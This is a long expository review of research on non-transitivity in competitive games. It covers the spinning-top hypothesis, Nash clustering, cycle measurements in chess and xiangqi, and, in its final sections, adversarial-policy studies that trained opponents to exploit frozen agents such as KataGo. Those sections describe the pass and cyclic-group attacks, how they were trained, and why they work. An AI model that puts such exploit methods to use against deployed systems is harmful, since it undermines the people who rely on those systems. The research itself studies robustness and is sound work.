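A NeurIPS reviewer of Czarnecki and colleagues' paper similarly objected that the construction seems to work in almost any game with enough moves, even one with randomly assigned outcomes, so long cycles can hardly be what makes a game interesting to people. The reviewer also pointed out that the paper has no theory of how the size of cycles changes with skill. Both criticisms seem correct about the theorem. NeurIPS accepted the paper as a borderline case, for its new perspective.

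The length of the longest cycle is also a poor measure of how non-transitive a set of strategies is. Suppose 1,000 strategies form a perfect ranking, except that the weakest beats the strongest. This one upset creates a cycle of length 1,000, yet only 998 of the roughly 166 million possible groups of three strategies form a cycle. Theorem 1 also covers tables with far more cycles, but the example shows that width needs a better measure than the longest cycle.

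### Layered games

To work out what the shape would mean for training, Czarnecki and colleagues start with an idealised version in which the strategies fall into layers. Every strategy in a stronger layer beats every strategy in a weaker one, so non-transitive cycles occur only within a layer. The layers get larger and then smaller from the strongest to the weakest.

The following game has three layers:

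| Payoff to the row | Champion | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Loser |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Champion | 0 | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Rock | −1 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Paper | −1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Scissors | −1 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| Loser | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

Plain self-play can get stuck in a cycle here. Starting from the loser, it may move to rock, then paper, then scissors, and then back to rock. The champion would be an improvement at every step, but nothing forces the learner to find it.

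Proposition 3 gives the size of the opponent population needed to rule this out. At each step, the learner finds a strategy that beats every member of the population and replaces an old member with it. The process always ends at the top if the population is at least as large as the strongest layer it has reached and that layer lies above the widest one. A population that starts below the widest layer must be at least as large as that layer.

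Suppose the strongest layer reached so far has three strategies and the population has three places. A newcomer beats the members from that layer, so it can't come from a weaker one. If it comes from the same layer, it must differ from those members, since no strategy beats itself. If newcomers keep coming from this layer and the oldest member leaves each time, the population eventually contains the whole layer. The next newcomer then has to come from a stronger layer. Above the widest layer, each layer is no larger than the one below, so a population that can hold one of these layers can also hold every stronger one.

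In the five-strategy game, the proposition gives a population size of three, which is sufficient whatever improvements the training method returns. A population of two would also be enough, because only the champion beats both rock and paper.

In this idealised setting, stronger learners need fewer opponents, and near the top plain self-play may be enough. But Czarnecki and colleagues assume that the top is narrow instead of deriving it. They say that real strategies do not fall into neat layers, and that nobody can find the size of the widest layer without searching the entire game tree. They present the result as an intuition for why training against a limited population can work.

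Adding a single strategy can also merge many layers into one. In the joker game, the numbers 1 to 10 alone would form ten layers of one strategy each. Adding the joker puts all eleven strategies in a single layer, because they now form a cycle in which each number beats the one below it, 1 beats the joker, and the joker beats 10. The proposition would then require a population of eleven.

### Nash clustering

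For games without neat layers, Czarnecki and colleagues use a looser grouping called Nash clustering. They find a Nash equilibrium of the results table and put the strategies that have positive probability in it into the first cluster. They then remove those strategies and repeat the process on the remaining table until no strategies are left. The order of the clusters measures transitive strength, and the number of strategies in a cluster measures non-transitivity.

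In the five-strategy game, the first equilibrium always plays the champion. Once the champion is removed, the next equilibrium mixes rock, paper and scissors equally. Removing those three leaves only the loser. The clusters therefore have sizes 1, 3 and 1, which gives the spinning-top shape.

A table can have several equilibria, and the clusters may depend on which one the researcher picks. Czarnecki and colleagues always use the equilibrium with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probabilities most evenly, because each table has only one such equilibrium.

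By Theorem 2, an earlier cluster never does worse than a later one when the best mixture from each is played. This follows almost directly from the definition, because the first cluster's equilibrium mixture scores at least 0 against every strategy in the table, including those in later clusters. The same holds for the second cluster against the strategies that remain after the first is removed, and so on. But a single strategy in a later cluster may still beat one in an earlier cluster.

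By Theorem 3, if a training population contains an entire cluster, then any new strategy that beats every member of the population belongs to a stronger cluster. If it did not, it would still have been in the table when the cluster formed, so the cluster's equilibrium mixture would score at least 0 against it. But the new strategy beats every strategy in that mixture, so the mixture must score below 0, which is a contradiction. The theorem applies even if the learner has not identified that its population contains an entire cluster.

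Both theorems hold for every finite symmetric zero-sum game, whatever its shape. They establish that clusters are ordered and that covering one is enough to move past it, but not that the clusters near the top are small.

Changing one result can change the clusters completely. If the loser in the five-strategy game beat the champion and all other results stayed the same, the equilibrium probabilities would be 1/3 each for the champion and the loser, and 1/9 each for rock, paper and scissors. All five strategies would then form one cluster. In the joker game, the first cluster contains 10, 9 and the joker, and each remaining number forms its own cluster, so the largest cluster is at the top. In both games, a strategy that loses to nearly all the others enters the top cluster because it beats the best one. A researcher whose sample omitted that strategy would find only one strategy in the top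 cluster.

The size of a cluster can also overstate non-transitivity. Ten unbeatable strategies that always draw with each other form a cluster of ten but contain no cycles. Czarnecki and colleagues say that Nash clustering may not be the best way to measure non-transitivity. Bertrand and colleagues, including two of the same researchers, later proposed another method. They rescale a table of win probabilities, write it as a sum of disc games, and prove that at most one of these disc games can be transitive. They call the whole game transitive if the largest disc game is transitive. This is a reasonable summary of how most pairings turn out, but a single upset in a large table would barely affect it.

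### What supports the narrow top

Everything proved so far is compatible with a game that is as wide at the top as in the middle. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not establish the spinning-top shape. In a game with perfect information, backward induction guarantees that some strategies at the very top belong to no cycle, but it does not show how wide the game is just below them. The narrowing is a hypothesis, supported only by the intuition about fading styles and by samples of strategies from nine games.

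A NeurIPS reviewer suspected that any table of results would look like a spinning top. If a coin flip decided every pairing, most strategies would beat about half of the others, and a plot of win rates would be bell-shaped.

For Nash clusters, the answer is no. A table without ties has exactly one equilibrium, which always uses an odd number of strategies. In *The Distribution of Optimal Strategies in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, Brandl (2016) shows that if the results are random, every odd-sized set of strategies is equally likely to be the one the equilibrium uses. With five strategies, the first cluster has size 1 with probability 5/16, size 3 with probability 10/16 and size 5 with probability 1/16, so its average size is 2.5. In general, the average is half the number of strategies.

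A random table of 1,000 strategies would therefore have a first cluster of about 500, then one of about 250, then 125 and so on, with the largest cluster at the top. So chance alone would not produce a sample of real strategies with small clusters at the top.

However, it may reveal less about the game. An appendix by Czarnecki and colleagues describes a "Random Game of Skill", in which each result is the difference between two players' skills plus a random effect specific to that pair. Both skills and pair effects follow bell curves. If 1,000 strategies have skills with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, about 80 lie within 0.1 of the average, but only about one lies within 0.1 of a skill of 3. Average strategies have many close rivals, so the pair effects often decide their games and create cycles, while the few strongest strategies have hardly any close rivals.

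This model produces a spinning top even though style matters exactly as much at the top as in the middle. The top is narrow because few strategies are there. Crowding alone could therefore produce the shape, which undermines the second intuition as its explanation. Collecting many more strong strategies should widen the top if crowding is responsible, but leave it fairly narrow if style fades with skill.

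Human data do not settle the question either. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) reports that non-transitivity among online chess players is highest at the ratings where most players are. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern for xiangqi (Chinese chess), based on more than 10,000 games.

### Similar players form rankings

In *The Almost Sure Evolution of Hierarchy Among Similar Competitors*, Cebra and Strang (2024) propose a different reason why cycles may be rare, which is that the players are similar. They describe each player by a list of numerical traits, such as the weights of a neural network, and assume that results vary smoothly with these traits. When all the players have similar traits, a linear approximation predicts their results well. Under this approximation, the outcome depends only on the difference between two players' ratings, so there are no cycles.

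Suppose the players' traits are spread over a distance κ around some point. As κ shrinks, the expected squared size of the transitive part shrinks like κ², and that of the cyclic part shrinks at least as fast as κ⁴. Halving the spread therefore reduces the transitive part's expected squared size to a quarter and the cyclic part's to a sixteenth or less. As κ approaches 0, the probability that the players form a perfect ranking approaches 1.

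The argument requires that some small change in traits would improve a player's results against the group, but at an equilibrium in the interior of the trait space, no such change exists to first order. If players have several traits and gather around such a point, the transitive and cyclic parts can shrink at the same rate, and cycles can survive however similar the players become.

The disc game shows both cases. A tight group of points near the rim lies within one half of the disc and so has a perfect ranking. An equally tight group around the centre can still contain rock-paper-scissors cycles, though the winning margins are small. The centre is the game's equilibrium, so in this game cycles remain where play is best.

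By this argument, successive checkpoints of one self-play training run could form a transitive ranking even in a game with many cycles, because they are likely to be similar. The same goes for a sample of strong programs that all learned in much the same way. Cebra and Strang cite Go as a case in which the choice of players may have hidden the cycles. Go had a reputation for being highly transitive before researchers trained adversaries for it.

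Their result also requires smoothness, which is questionable for Go. A slight change in a network's weights can change its move at a critical moment, and therefore who wins the game. Averaging over many games reduces this effect, but perhaps not enough for the approximation to hold between checkpoints some distance apart.

### From the shape to a theory of training

If non-transitivity decreases as skill rises, a learner can avoid most of it by starting at a high skill level. Czarnecki and colleagues argue that tree search, a suitable network design and imitation of human games all help by giving the learner a strong first strategy and keeping it from playing many of the weak ones. The more these methods help, the simpler the rest of the training can be.

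This would explain why AlphaZero, which searches before every move, needed only self-play. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, began by imitating humans and still trained against a league of opponents, including "exploiters", agents trained to find weaknesses in the others. Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that the more elaborate a project's way of choosing opponents, the more of the spinning top it probably had to explore.

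They attach two conditions to this reading: the hypothesis is true of these games, and each project produced roughly the best agent possible. Because the reading assumes the hypothesis, the history of these programs can't be evidence for it. The second condition is also doubtful if "best" means hard to exploit. When plain self-play produces a program that beats every human, it has been enough to reach that level of strength, but there could still be cycles involving opponents the program never met.

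A learner that jumps ahead may leave parts of a cluster uncovered, so Czarnecki and colleagues suggest making each new generation the weakest one that beats the previous generation, so that the population covers one cluster after another as it improves. This should become easier as the clusters get smaller. They warn against deliberately training agents to lose to certain opponents to create cycles in the population, because there are too many ways to lose and the other agents learn nothing from most of them.

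Czarnecki and colleagues' most important caveat is that non-transitivity may harm algorithms more than it harms people. A person playing Go tries to play well in general, while training may produce a weak strategy that happens to beat the current opponents. They mention that human players found exploits of this kind against OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2, and that AlphaStar's league produced exploiters.

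This caveat makes a strong start less reassuring. Search and a well-designed network let a learner skip much of the wide middle of the spinning top, so it rarely practises against the strategies there. If one of those strategies beats it, as the joker beats 10, training may never reveal the weakness.

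## Measured tables of who beats whom, from programs and human players

To test whether the spinning top narrows at its upper end, Czarnecki and colleagues collected results tables for nine games. Eight are small board games: tic-tac-toe, misère tic-tac-toe (in which completing a line loses), Connect Four, Hex on a 3×3 board, and Quoridor and Go, each on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. The ninth is StarCraft II. A 3×3 Go board allows at most 3⁹ = 19,683 arrangements of stones, compared with roughly 10¹⁷⁰ on the full board, and it has no room for the large groups whose life or death often decides a full-size game.

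### How the board games were sampled

Even tic-tac-toe has far too many strategies to list, so Czarnecki and colleagues built 2,000 agents for each board game to try to cover all levels of skill. Most use alpha-beta search, which looks a fixed number of moves ahead and assumes that both sides will play their best. The rest use Monte Carlo tree search, as AlphaZero does, but without a neural network. Each search setting has 50 versions with different random seeds, so that agents of similar strength play differently.

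| Type of agent | Search depth or budget | Number of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha-beta, tries to win, moves at random if it can't see the end of the game | 0 to 9 moves | 500 |
| Alpha-beta, tries to win, treats unfinished lines as draws | 1 to 9 moves | 450 |
| Alpha-beta, tries to lose, moves at random if it can't see the end | 1 to 9 moves | 450 |
| Alpha-beta, tries to lose, treats unfinished lines as draws | 1 to 9 moves | 450 |
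| Monte Carlo tree search | 10, 100 or 1,000 simulations | 150 |

Every pair of agents played twice, once with each colour. Agents with identical results against all opponents counted as one strategy, which left about 1,000 strategies per game on average.

The 900 agents that try to lose are meant to fill in the bottom of the spinning top. A NeurIPS reviewer of Czarnecki and colleagues' paper doubted the value of these agents, arguing that nobody would design them in practice, and suggested random play as a more natural lower limit.

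In the longer games, the sample probably covers the skill range less evenly than it appears to in the table. A game of Connect Four can last 42 moves, so an agent that moves at random until its search reaches the end of the game plays mostly at random, whether it is set to win or to lose. The sample has 950 such agents, and in long games many of them must be of similar, middling strength. Czarnecki and colleagues added the 150 Monte Carlo agents because alpha-beta search at depth 9 could not produce strong play in many of the games. The top of the table for those games therefore depends largely on the Monte Carlo agents.

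### The measured shapes

For each of nine games, Czarnecki and colleagues plotted the size of each Nash cluster against its strength, meaning its average result against the other clusters. Every plot bulged in the middle. In 3×3 Go, the largest clusters were of middling strength, and cluster size fell quickly toward both the weak and strong ends.

The strongest clusters in 3×3 Go still contained several strategies. Czarnecki and colleagues attribute this to the board's symmetries, since an opening in one corner is equivalent to the same opening in any other. They also note that choosing the most evenly spread equilibrium can make the top look wider than necessary. This biases the result against their hypothesis, so it can't explain the narrow tops.

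They fitted a skewed bell curve to each plot but didn't measure how well it fits. Another reviewer thought the fit looked close for 4×4 Quoridor and poor for StarCraft II. A third pointed out that the bulge appears at high skill levels in some games and low ones in others, which makes it harder to say when a learner should expect cycles.

For comparison, the same analysis was run on games that people don't play for fun. One is Blotto, in which each player secretly divides 10 units among 5 fields and scores the number of fields where they have more units, minus the number where they have fewer. There are 1,001 ways to divide the units. Clusters keep growing as strength increases, because any fixed arrangement has a simple counter. For example, 4-3-2-1-0 loses four of the five fields to 0-4-3-2-1, which loses four to 1-0-4-3-2, and so on through a cycle of five arrangements. A good player therefore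 has to mix many arrangements of the same numbers.

Kuhn poker, a toy version of poker with three cards, looked similar to Blotto. The disc game also lacked the spinning-top shape, as did an artificial game in which Elo ratings determine every result. So Nash clustering doesn't automatically produce the shape.

But the comparison games also differ from the real ones in how the researchers chose the strategies. They listed every strategy in Blotto and Kuhn poker, and drew the Elo game's ratings evenly between 0 and 2,000. The Elo game didn't count as a spinning top even when they added random noise to its results. Their Random Game of Skill is also noisy, but it does have the spinning-top shape. One difference is that its skills follow a bell curve, so most strategies are about average. This fits the idea that having many strategies of middling skill can produce the bulge. Another difference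 is that the Elo formula flattens large gaps in skill.

### Perfect play in small games

Tic-tac-toe, misère tic-tac-toe and 3×3 Hex last at most nine moves, so an alpha-beta search of depth 9 reaches the end of every game and plays perfectly. A perfect player can't belong to a non-transitive cycle, so the top of the table in these games had to be free of cycles.

The small games are evidence that cycles get rarer close to perfect play, but nobody knows how close the best Go programs are to perfect play on a full board. Although they are at the top of the human scale, on the scale from the worst possible strategy to the best they may still be in the wide part of the spinning top, where cycles are common.

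Czarnecki and colleagues also analysed tic-tac-toe without sampling. They considered only players who search to a given depth, and calculated how much information these players could still send each other through their moves. As the depth increases, the players have fewer acceptable moves, and the cycle length that Theorem 1 guarantees falls rapidly.

Strong players have less freedom because most moves are mistakes, which is a reason to expect a narrow top. However, a falling lower bound doesn't prove that the cycles get shorter. Full-board Go also leaves strong players far more freedom than tic-tac-toe does, since many positions offer several moves of about equal value.

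In one invented game, Czarnecki and colleagues could list every strategy. The players share a visible bit that starts at 0. On each turn, a player can flip it, leave it alone, or end the game by guessing its value, and a correct guess wins. With three turns per player there are 161 strategies, and they form a clear spinning top with clusters of up to 40. Because every strategy is included, biased sampling can't explain the result. But it is an odd game of skill, because the bit is visible and the first player can win at once by guessing 0.

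### The StarCraft II table

The StarCraft II table covers 900 agents from DeepMind's training of AlphaStar. Czarnecki and colleagues call it their least controlled sample and say it describes the games that AlphaStar's training produced, not necessarily StarCraft II itself.

The cone in this table has a narrow bottom, even though none of the agents tries to lose. Czarnecki and colleagues explain this by the order of training. AlphaStar's developers trained later agents to beat all the earlier ones, but the earliest agents never had a chance to learn a defence, so they lose to almost all the others.

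The same reasoning applies to the top. The last agents learned to beat the earlier ones, and training stopped before any later agent learned to beat them. They would look strong against everyone in the table even if many unexplored strategies could beat them. So the narrow top in this table may also result from the order of training.

### Simulated learning on the tables

Czarnecki and colleagues also used these tables to simulate learning. At each step, a new strategy that beats the pool on average replaces the pool's oldest member. Each pool starts with the weakest strategies in the table, and if several replacements qualify, the learner picks the weakest. They chose this rule to offset the sample's bias towards strong strategies and to make the process more like ordinary training.

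Under this rule, a pool of one in the five-strategy game from the previous section would cycle through rock, paper and scissors forever, while a pool of two would reach the champion. Small pools also cycled in all of the real games. Larger pools got stronger before getting stuck in a cycle, and above some critical size the learner reached the best strategy in almost every experiment. In the Elo game, a pool of one was always enough.

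These runs add little evidence about the real games beyond the tables. The learner can look through a complete list of about 1,000 strategies and find an improvement whenever one exists, which no training method can do in full-board Go. Also, the best strategy is only the best one in the sample.

Reaching it also doesn't make the learner hard to exploit. In the joker game, a pool of one climbs from 1 to 10, switches to the joker and returns to 1. A pool of two that starts with 1 and the joker climbs until it contains 9 and 10, then stops. The joker beats 10 but loses to 9, so it doesn't beat the pool on average. The larger pool succeeds by the standard of these experiments, but anyone who plays 10 still loses to the joker every time.

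### How much a single rating misses

Bertrand and colleagues measured how badly Elo predicts results when a game is partly cyclic. They blended an Elo game with a disc game in different proportions, hid 20% of the results, and predicted them from the rest using both Elo and their own method, which describes a table as one disc game or a sum of several. The typical errors below, in percentage points of win probability, are the square roots of their reported mean squared errors.

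| Share of the Elo game in the blend | Elo | One disc game | Two disc games |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | under 0.1 | under 0.1 | under 0.1 |
| 75% | 10 | 10 | 3 |
| 50% | 19 | 18 | 5 |
| 25% | 25 | 11 | 2 |
| 0% | 28 | 0.2 | under 0.1 |

Elo's predictions are already off by about 10 points when a quarter of the blend is cyclic. Two disc games predict much better but require four numbers per player, where Elo requires one.

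A single disc game can also describe games that are transitive but don't fit Elo. In that case each player i has a strength sᵢ and a positive "consistency" vᵢ, and the chance that i beats j is

1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = vᵢvⱼ(sᵢ − sⱼ)

The stronger player is always the favourite, so there are no cycles. Consistency determines how reliably a player beats weaker opponents and loses to stronger ones. The three players whom Elo ranked in the wrong order fit this formula with strengths of 2, 1.2 and 0 and consistencies of 0.1, 2.5 and 1. Player 1 is the strongest but so inconsistent that it wins only 55% of its games against either opponent, while player 2 beats player 3 about 95% of the time.

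When Bertrand and colleagues applied their method to the tables from the nine-game study, the largest disc game was transitive for Go and for AlphaStar. This agrees with the spinning-top plots, but it comes from the same samples, so it isn't independent evidence about strategies outside those samples.

### Human chess

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* repeats the cluster analysis on games between people. The researchers collected over a billion games from two online platforms, Lichess and the Free Internet Chess Server (FICS). They sampled 120,000 Lichess games from each month, so each yearly table is based on about 1.4 million games.

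A strategy in these tables is a band of Elo ratings, not a player. To get the result between two bands, the researchers averaged the first band's results with White and with Black. Where there were no games, they filled in the result the Elo formula predicts.

They measured non-transitivity by the size of the Nash clusters and by the number of cycles of length three, which is easy to compute. Let A be a table with a 1 wherever the row beats the column and a 0 everywhere else. Each diagonal entry of A³ (A multiplied by itself twice) is the number of ways to leave a strategy and return to it in three wins, which equals the number of three-strategy cycles it belongs to. This doesn't work for longer cycles, because the count includes paths that visit the same strategy twice.

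Both measures peaked at ratings between 1300 and 1700, where most players are, in every Lichess table from 2013 to 2020 and in the FICS table for 2019. The clusters were never much larger than 50 bands, and in simulated learning, pools of 50 or more reached the top. The researchers suggest that non-transitivity may explain why many players get stuck at these ratings, since they must learn to handle many different styles before they can improve.

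It is hard to see how style could produce these cycles, though, because each rating band pools the games of many people, whose individual styles should largely cancel out. A cycle would mean, for example, that players rated 1500 beat those rated 1520, who beat those rated 1540, who beat those rated 1500.

Chance is a more likely cause of many of these cycles. Under the Elo formula, a band rated 20 points higher wins about 53% of its games, and it takes roughly 1,200 games to distinguish that reliably from an even contest. With 200 bands there would be 19,900 pairings, and 1.4 million games would give each pairing an average of about 70. If chance decided every result among three bands, they would form a cycle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles.

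Filling in missing results with Elo predictions makes the problem worse. These predictions can't contain cycles, and games are most likely to be missing at very high and very low ratings, where there are few players. Noise in the middle and cycle-free predictions at the ends could together produce at least part of the bulge.

Bertrand and colleagues avoided some of these problems by looking at individual players. They used 4.7 million Lichess games from August 2019 to May 2020 between a player rated at least 2400 and one rated at least 2200, and kept only pairs who had met many times. The best-fitting disc game was fully transitive with more than 80 games per pair and still strongly transitive with 60 or 70. In 1.7 million StarCraft II tournament games, the results were less transitive than in chess, even for pairs with more than 200 games.

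This is better evidence that results among strong human players nearly follow a ranking, because the apparent non-transitivity faded as the estimates got more accurate. But a single disc game only summarizes a table, which can still contain individual cycles. Restricting the data to frequent opponents also leaves most pairings empty, and a cycle is visible only if all its members have played each other.

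*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* says its conclusions should also hold for Go, but it leaves that test to future work.

### Xiangqi players and AlphaZero checkpoints

*JiangJun* applies the same method to just over 10,000 games of xiangqi from the online platform PlayOK. It again finds the largest clusters at middling ratings, and the most three-strategy cycles among rating bands that win 40% to 60% of the time. The weaknesses of the chess tables are more serious here. Even 50 bands would leave about eight games per pairing, and the researchers also filled the gaps with Elo predictions.

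A small experiment with three checkpoints from an AlphaZero-style training run for xiangqi is more relevant to self-play. The researchers call the checkpoints black, red and blue. Black beat red with probability 0.62, and red beat blue with probability 0.54. The researchers then write that red beat black with probability 0.63, which contradicts the first result. The cycle they describe requires blue to have beaten black.

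If so, the three checkpoints form a non-transitive cycle, and later checkpoints did not always beat earlier ones. The evidence is weakest for red's win over blue. Each pair played at least 100 games, and in 100 games without draws, a player would score 54 or more against an equal opponent about a quarter of the time. So red and blue may be equal, in which case there is no full cycle.

The results would still be a poor fit for a single rating. If blue beats black 63% of the time and black beats red 62% of the time, Elo predicts that blue beats red about 74% of the time, but blue won only 46%. With 100 games per pair, chance would rarely produce such a large gap, although the gap is less surprising if the researchers picked this trio out of many. The experiment is reasonable evidence that Elo gains between checkpoints don't always add up, and weaker evidence of a cycle.

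### Opponents missing from the tables

Most of these tables are much closer to a ranking than chance would make them. If coin flips decided every pairing among ten players, the results would form a perfect ranking only about once in ten million tries. *Similarity Suppresses Cyclicity* (Cebra and Strang, 2022), which introduced the argument about similar competitors, starts from the puzzle that most possible systems are cyclic but real competition is mostly transitive.

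The narrow top in the board games may be partly due to similarity among the strongest agents. They all run a deep search for the best move, and agents of the same type and depth differ only in their random seeds. Cebra and Strang's theorem requires smoothness, so it may not cover these agents, but the sample could still contain much less variety than strong play allows.

A larger sample of the same kind would not fix this. If none of 1,000 strategies drawn at random from some source beats a strong agent, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 0.3% of the strategies from that source would beat it, since (1 − 0.003)¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In full-board Go, a far smaller share than 0.3% could still be an astronomical number of strategies. The estimate also applies only to strategies from that source, and an opponent trained specifically to beat the agent comes from a different one.

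Of the tables for the nine games, only the one for StarCraft II includes agents of this kind, the exploiters in AlphaStar's league. According to Czarnecki and colleagues, non-transitivity began to appear in that table as the exploiters joined the population.

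## Experiments that trained opponents to beat strong Go programs

Researchers look for opponents that such tables leave out by training an adversary against a frozen program, the victim. Because the victim never changes, its replies are part of the environment, and training the adversary is a single-player learning problem whose ideal solution is the best response to the victim.

### Two forerunners

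In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) trained adversaries against simulated robots that had learned by self-play. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a finish line while a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker stopped the runner 47% of the time. An adversary stopped it 86% of the time, after less than 3% as much training as the runner had received. The adversary never stood up. It lay on the ground in contorted positions, and the runner fell over without being touched. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain this, since blockers that moved at random or not at all won less than 1% of games.

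When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner beat the adversary in 99% of games but lost 78% of games to the normal blocker. These results form a non-transitive cycle: the normal blocker beats the blindfolded runner, which beats the adversary, which beats the sighted runner, which narrowly beats the normal blocker. The attack worked less well in a sumo game where a player who falls over loses immediately. There the adversary did better than ordinary opponents against only one of three victims.

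Timbers and colleagues trained best responses to replicas of AlphaZero in Go. Training directly against replicas that used 800 visits per move gave win rates of about 20% and 40%, depending on the replica. The win rate rose to around 90% when training started against a replica with one visit and then moved up through 10, 50, 100, 200 and 400 visits to 800. Wang and colleagues give the win rates as 90% against the replica without search and 65% at 800 visits.

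The 20% and 40% figures come from two replicas that differed only in how their value networks learned. The replica that lost 40% of its games to its adversary was the stronger player, beating the other replica about 77% of the time. So a change that improves head-to-head results may also make a program easier to exploit. The evidence is weak, though, with only two replicas and neither adversary winning most of its games.

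The replicas' strength is also uncertain because they never played a human or a publicly available program of similar strength. Wang and colleagues' estimates for the 800-visit replica ranged from the level of a top-300 human player to slightly superhuman, depending on which chain of Elo comparisons they used.

### How to train an adversary for KataGo

Wang and colleagues chose KataGo because it was the strongest Go program anyone could download. They allowed themselves "grey-box" access, meaning they could run KataGo's network on any position but not use its weights. They mainly attacked the strongest KataGo network with a reliable rating at the time.

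The adversary learns in much the same way as KataGo, but it plays its training games against the victim instead of itself. It learns only from positions where it is about to move, because learning from the victim's turns would train it to imitate the victim.

The main change is that the adversary's search draws the victim's replies from the victim's own policy network. An ordinary search picks good replies for the opponent, so it rejects any trap that has a simple defence. Suppose a trap wins (+1) if the victim ignores it and loses (−1) if the victim defends, and the victim's policy network gives the defence a probability of 2%. An ordinary search scores the trap at close to −1 once it has found the defence, while the adversary's search scores it at 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96.

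This exactly models a victim that plays without search, apart from a small averaging step that KataGo uses, but it underestimates a victim that searches. A slower version runs the victim's whole search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. That multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so Wang and colleagues used it only in some tests.

The adversary's network began with random weights. It was small and needed about a fiftieth of the computation that the victim's network used to evaluate a position. A random network loses almost every game against KataGo, which gives it little to learn from. Wang and colleagues therefore started the adversary against an old, weak checkpoint and moved it to a stronger one whenever it won more than half of its games. Like self-play, this curriculum keeps the opponent close to the learner's level.

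An adversary could beat KataGo simply by playing better Go. To rule this out, Wang and colleagues tracked how much training the adversary needed and checked whether it lost to players whom KataGo beats.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained only against KataGo without search, and it won 1,047 of 1,048 games. Its training took the equivalent of about 20 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo.

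The adversary secures one corner and leaves stray stones in the large area that KataGo controls. KataGo would win easily under human rules, but under the computer rules it gets no points for the empty space around those stones until it captures them. KataGo passes without capturing them, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game with the adversary ahead.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After KataGo's last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average it predicted a win by about 134 points, although KataGo was one move from losing by 86.

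Passing was a real mistake in the game KataGo was playing, not just a technicality of the rules. KataGo's network receives the rules as an input, and it had trained on these rules at least as often as on any other set. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass as a human would.

But a little search prevents the mistake. With 8 visits per move, KataGo lost only 15% of its games. A version of the adversary that simulated KataGo's search won 88% of its games at 8 visits but only 8% at 16, and the attack stopped working at 32. KataGo without search plays at about the level of a weak professional, so the pass attack provides little evidence about superhuman play.

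### The cyclic-group attack

Wang and colleagues then blocked this attack with a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing too early, and trained a second adversary against the patched program. They started with a very early checkpoint, progressed to the latest network, and then raised KataGo's search in stages from one visit to 131,072. This adversary learned the cyclic-group attack, which also works on the original KataGo.

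| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Adversary's wins | Win rate | Wins minus losses, per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Patched | 1,048 of 1,048 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,007 of 1,052 | 95.7% | 0.91 |
| 4,096 | Original | 973 of 1,000 | 97.3% | 0.95 |
| 1,000,000 | Original | 41 of 50 | 82% | 0.64 |
| 10,000,000 | Original | 36 of 50 | 72% | 0.44 |

The adversary used 600 visits per move throughout. If each side plays both colours equally often, the last column estimates a lower bound on KataGo's exploitability. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is far stronger than any human, but its estimated exploitability is above 0.9, close to the maximum of 1.

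The last two rows are less precise because they come from 50 games each. The true win rate at ten million visits could plausibly be between about 58% and 84%, so the adversary probably wins more often than it loses. Few people could use that setting, since one move takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware.

The adversary tended to win or lose by large margins. *Cyclic attack*, an online collection of its games, includes eight against KataGo with ten million visits. The adversary won six by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and lost the other two by 127.5 and 282.5 points. It gives up most of the board to set its trap, so it loses heavily when the trap fails.

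Wang and colleagues also tried the adversary on smaller boards, and it built its rings and won games only on boards of at least 12×12. The 3×3 and 4×4 Go tables of Czarnecki and colleagues therefore could not have included this attack, however many strategies they sampled.

### How the ring forms and dies

A strong Go player on the team analysed a typical win against the patched KataGo with 1,600 visits. The adversary played White.

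1. **Moves 1 to 19.** White plays poor opening moves. Before move 10, KataGo already estimates its chance of winning at more than 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage.
2. **Moves 20 to 73.** White builds a small group in one quarter of the board that looks dead by normal standards. Elsewhere it plays mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which leaves the centre to KataGo.
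3. **Moves 74 to 188.** White starts to use its "dead" stones as the core of a trap. KataGo's stones around the core join up into a ring, and White slowly surrounds the ring from outside.
4. **Move 189.** White cuts off the last escape. Until then KataGo could have saved the ring with a straightforward move that even someone who had played for a few months might find, and it would have won by a huge margin.
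5. **The rest of the game.** Play continues for another 109 moves, but KataGo has no way to recover.

The ring is caught between White's core inside it and White's wall outside it. To save it, KataGo has to connect it to another of its groups or capture some of the surrounding stones. If KataGo does neither, White fills the ring's liberties and captures the whole ring. This also frees the core, so a single capture can decide the game.

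KataGo's estimate of its winning chances stays above 99% for most of a typical game and then collapses, often just one move before the capture. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, notes that the ring may have been beyond saving for many moves by then. In one game the estimate swung back and forth between moves 248 and 272, during a ko fight, before settling on a loss. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed much more gradually.

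### Why KataGo misjudges rings

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested that the network may miscount the liberties of ring-shaped chains. To judge whether a chain is safe, the network counts its liberties by passing information along the chain from point to point. On a ring, the information can return to where it started. If the network can't detect this, it counts the same liberties again and rates the ring as very safe.

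Wang and colleagues tested whether the ring shape itself causes the error. They made pairs of positions that differed by only one or two stones, with the ring closed in one and broken in the other. The change had almost no effect on the score, on which groups were alive or on the best next move. Yet many KataGo checkpoints evaluated the two positions very differently. Inside the network, the difference was clearest in a few channels of the 26th layer.

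This is good evidence that closed rings trigger the mistake, but it doesn't show that double counting is the mechanism. Such rings are very rare in normal play, so the network has few chances to correct the error through self-play.

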